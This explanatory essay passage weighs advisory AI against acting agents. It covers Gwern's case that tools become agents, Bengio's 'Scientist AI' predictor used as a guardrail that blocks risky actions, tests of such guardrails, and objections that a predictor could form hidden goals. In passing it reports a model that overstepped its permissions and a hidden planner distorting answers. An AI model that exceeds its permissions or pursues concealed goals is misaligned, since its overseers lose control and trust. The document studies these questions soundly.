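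People may even have good reasons to follow advice that harms them all. Suppose 4,000 drivers cross a city by two routes. Each route has a wide road that always takes 45 minutes and a narrow one that takes a minute for every 100 cars on it. With 2,000 drivers on each route, everyone needs 20 + 45 = 65 minutes. Then a navigation app discovers a side street that links the two narrow roads in almost no time. It correctly tells each driver that the narrow roads are faster, and soon all 4,000 are using both:

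> 40 + 40 = 80 minutes

The app only gives advice, but it has changed the traffic so that everyone now arrives 15 minutes later than before. Any driver can ignore the app, but one who went back to a wide road would need 40 + 45 = 85 minutes. Mathematicians call this Braess's paradox, and critics often accuse navigation apps of causing it in cities such as Los Angeles.

### Would systems that act win anyway?

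Even if a machine that only advises were safer, people might not settle for one. *Tools want to become agents* argues that when someone asks a tool how best to use their resources, the tool is itself a very powerful resource, so the best plan may be to let it act.

The essayist Gwern Branwen makes a longer case in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, most of which predates ChatGPT. His economic argument is that the human becomes the bottleneck. Suppose a program takes one second to find a trade and a trader takes one second to approve it. If the program becomes a thousand times faster, the pair still need just over a second, so their speed only almost doubles. A rival whose equally fast program trades without approval needs a thousandth of a second.

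The human can also start to make the results worse. In "advanced chess", people play with a computer's help. At first they chose most of the moves themselves, and later they picked from the computer's suggestions. By about 2007, human mistakes, including clicks on the wrong square, increasingly decided games. Gwern also questions whether pilots still make flying safer, since human error causes most airline accidents, but this example is weaker because accident statistics leave out the crashes that pilots prevented.

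The spread of agents since 2025 supports the economic argument fairly well. Many programmers already let coding agents run without approving each step, and card companies are writing standards for shopping agents. Bengio himself told Robert Wiblin in a 2026 interview that the world is demanding and building agents. This shows that people want agents, but not that agents do better work. Competition also hasn't removed every limit on agents. A physician in Utah still had to approve every AI prescription renewal in August 2026, and OpenAI shelved a model that overstepped its permissions. Gwern allowed that law and fear of disaster might slow or stop adoption, and they should be most effective where one regulator can bind all the competitors.

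Gwern also argues that systems which act learn better, because they can choose what to learn from. Suppose a chemist wants to know at which of 1,000 temperature settings a reaction starts. A system that picks each test after seeing the last result can halve the range every time, so it needs 10 tests. Someone who has to choose all the tests in advance needs 999 to be sure. Gwern adds that an agent can always choose not to act, so it should do at least as well as a tool. That is true only if the agent has learned when not to act, and it concerns performance, not safety.

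The learning argument is sound, but a system doesn't need much freedom to learn. Many of the "actions" in the essay are choices about which examples to study or how long to compute, which a system can make without access to outside resources such as bank accounts. The chemist could also run the 10 tests by hand. Bengio and colleagues propose this division of labour for science, in which the machine suggests the most informative experiments and people carry them out. Language models also acquired most of their knowledge without acting, by predicting fixed collections of text. Learning by trial and error seems to matter more for skill at long tasks than for knowledge.

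*Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) describes advanced AI as a set of services and questions whether it should be pictured as a single agent with goals. A company could then use one system for forecasting and another for payments, without giving either authority over the whole job.

### A predictor without goals

Bengio and colleagues would prefer that nobody build very powerful general agents, but they also propose a way to supervise such agents. Their "Scientist AI" would estimate how likely statements are to be true without pursuing any goal in the world. One part generates theories that could explain the data, and another uses the theories to answer questions. Bengio now leads this research at LawZero, a nonprofit in Montreal.

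Two training choices are meant to keep the system from developing goals. First, the training data separate "someone claimed X" from "X is true". If a thousand websites praise a cold remedy, the system has to explain why they do, and the best explanation may be that they sell it. Second, training never rewards the system for what happens after it gives an answer, so influencing people earns it no reward.

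*AI Safety* (2026) gives the example of an agent that proposes to install a software patch. In the 2025 design, the Scientist AI first considers what the safety rule might mean, since "Don't disrupt customers" could forbid a minute's outage or only a lasting loss of data. It then estimates the probability that the patch would break the rule under at least one plausible reading. If the probability is above a set limit, the surrounding software blocks the patch.

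Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, compare the risk of acting with the risk of holding back. Their guardrail limits how much an action may raise the logarithm of the odds of harm, which amounts to limiting how many times larger the odds may become. With invented figures, the two tests can give opposite results:

| Proposed action | Risk of harm without it | Risk of harm with it | Limit of 5% on the risk | Odds may at most double |
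|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency drug | 20% | 10% | Blocked | Allowed (odds fall by more than half) |
| Software patch | 1% | 3% | Allowed | Blocked (odds triple) |

The simple limit would withhold a drug that halves the patient's risk, because it treats doing nothing as safe. Comparing the risk of acting with the risk of doing nothing avoids that mistake, but it would also block an action that raises a risk from one in a million to three in a million. This may be right for catastrophes, but it would be far too strict for ordinary business. Under either test, the predictor no longer just advises, because software uses its estimate to decide whether an action is allowed, much as lenders used SCHUFA's scores to refuse loans.

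The 2026 paper also argues that training is very unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor, one that would let serious harm through. Let R be the largest share of dangerous predictors at any level of training error, before training favours some predictors over others. Let C be the most that training could multiply that share. Then

> probability of a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R

If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the probability would be at most one in a million. The dispute is about whether R and C are that small. Bengio and colleagues argue that R is small because a dangerous predictor would have to understate harm in a coordinated way across many questions, and that C is small because training gives no reward for doing so.

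LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) calls this a formal case resting on assumptions, and says the team has proposed experiments to test them. The case doesn't cover honest mistakes, deliberate misuse or agents built on top of the predictor. The paper also sets out what separating claims from facts must achieve, but gives no finished algorithm for doing it.

### Tests and objections

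Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested a similar arrangement in *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*, using ordinary language models as the predictors. On digital office tasks, they either gave the agent the prediction as advice or let the prediction block the action. Advice raised the safety score for two of the four models and lowered it for the other two. Blocking raised it for all four, by 3 to 10 points out of 100, but used about six times as much text processing. In simulated household tasks, blocking increased the share of jobs confirmed as safely completed for only one model.

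Some of the safety gains remained when the researchers corrupted the predictions, so part of the benefit may come from making the agent stop and try again. The predictions were also much less reliable for harm further in the future. These predictors weren't trained by Bengio's method, so the results don't test his claims about honesty, but they do suggest that an honest predictor would need to be much better at foreseeing delayed harm.

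*Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) proves that any program which labels every agent safe or unsafe is wrong about at least one. The proof constructs an agent that looks up its own label and does the opposite. But a guardrail that labels doubtful agents unsafe would err on this agent by blocking it when it is harmless. The proof also doesn't establish how often such a program would be wrong about the agents people actually build.

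*Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI* objects that the system would run into the same alignment failures as an agent. A commenter on the forum LessWrong, responding to the announcement of *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, suggests how this could happen. A powerful enough predictor would probably form hypotheses about itself, and something like lasting goals could arise wherever its model of the world was wrong, even if it never made a false prediction. Bengio and colleagues argue that a hidden planner would have to distort many answers, but this addresses a different worry. For predictions that are accurate but influential, like those about the bank, they would have separate, auditable software choose among the self-consistent answers, using criteria that someone would have to write.

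### Which tasks suit advice, and which suit action

Relying on advice alone causes problems that are easy to overlook because each is small. People reply late or not at all, and they reject good advice, as the clinicians in Kenya often did. Limiting a machine to advice is meant to prevent harm that is rarer and larger, as at the trading firm Knight Capital, one of Gwern's examples, where software acted faster than staff could work out what had gone wrong. Most months pass without such a disaster, so a company that compares monthly results will tend to prefer the agent until one happens.

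The case for advice is strongest when a delay does little harm and people can test the answer before relying on it. A system that suggests new drugs fits this well, because a candidate has to pass laboratory tests and clinical trials before doctors prescribe it. The case for action is strongest for narrow tasks that leave no time for a human to decide, such as pulling up an F-16 to avoid a crash, or that recur thousands of times with minor, reversible errors, such as blocking suspicious card payments.

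Neither side of this debate has a good answer for advice that is both consequential and too complex to check, such as a new control program for a power grid. The engineers who receive it can install it on trust or reject it without knowing whether it is sound. They would do better to require the program in parts small enough to test, and to run it on a simulated grid before installing it.
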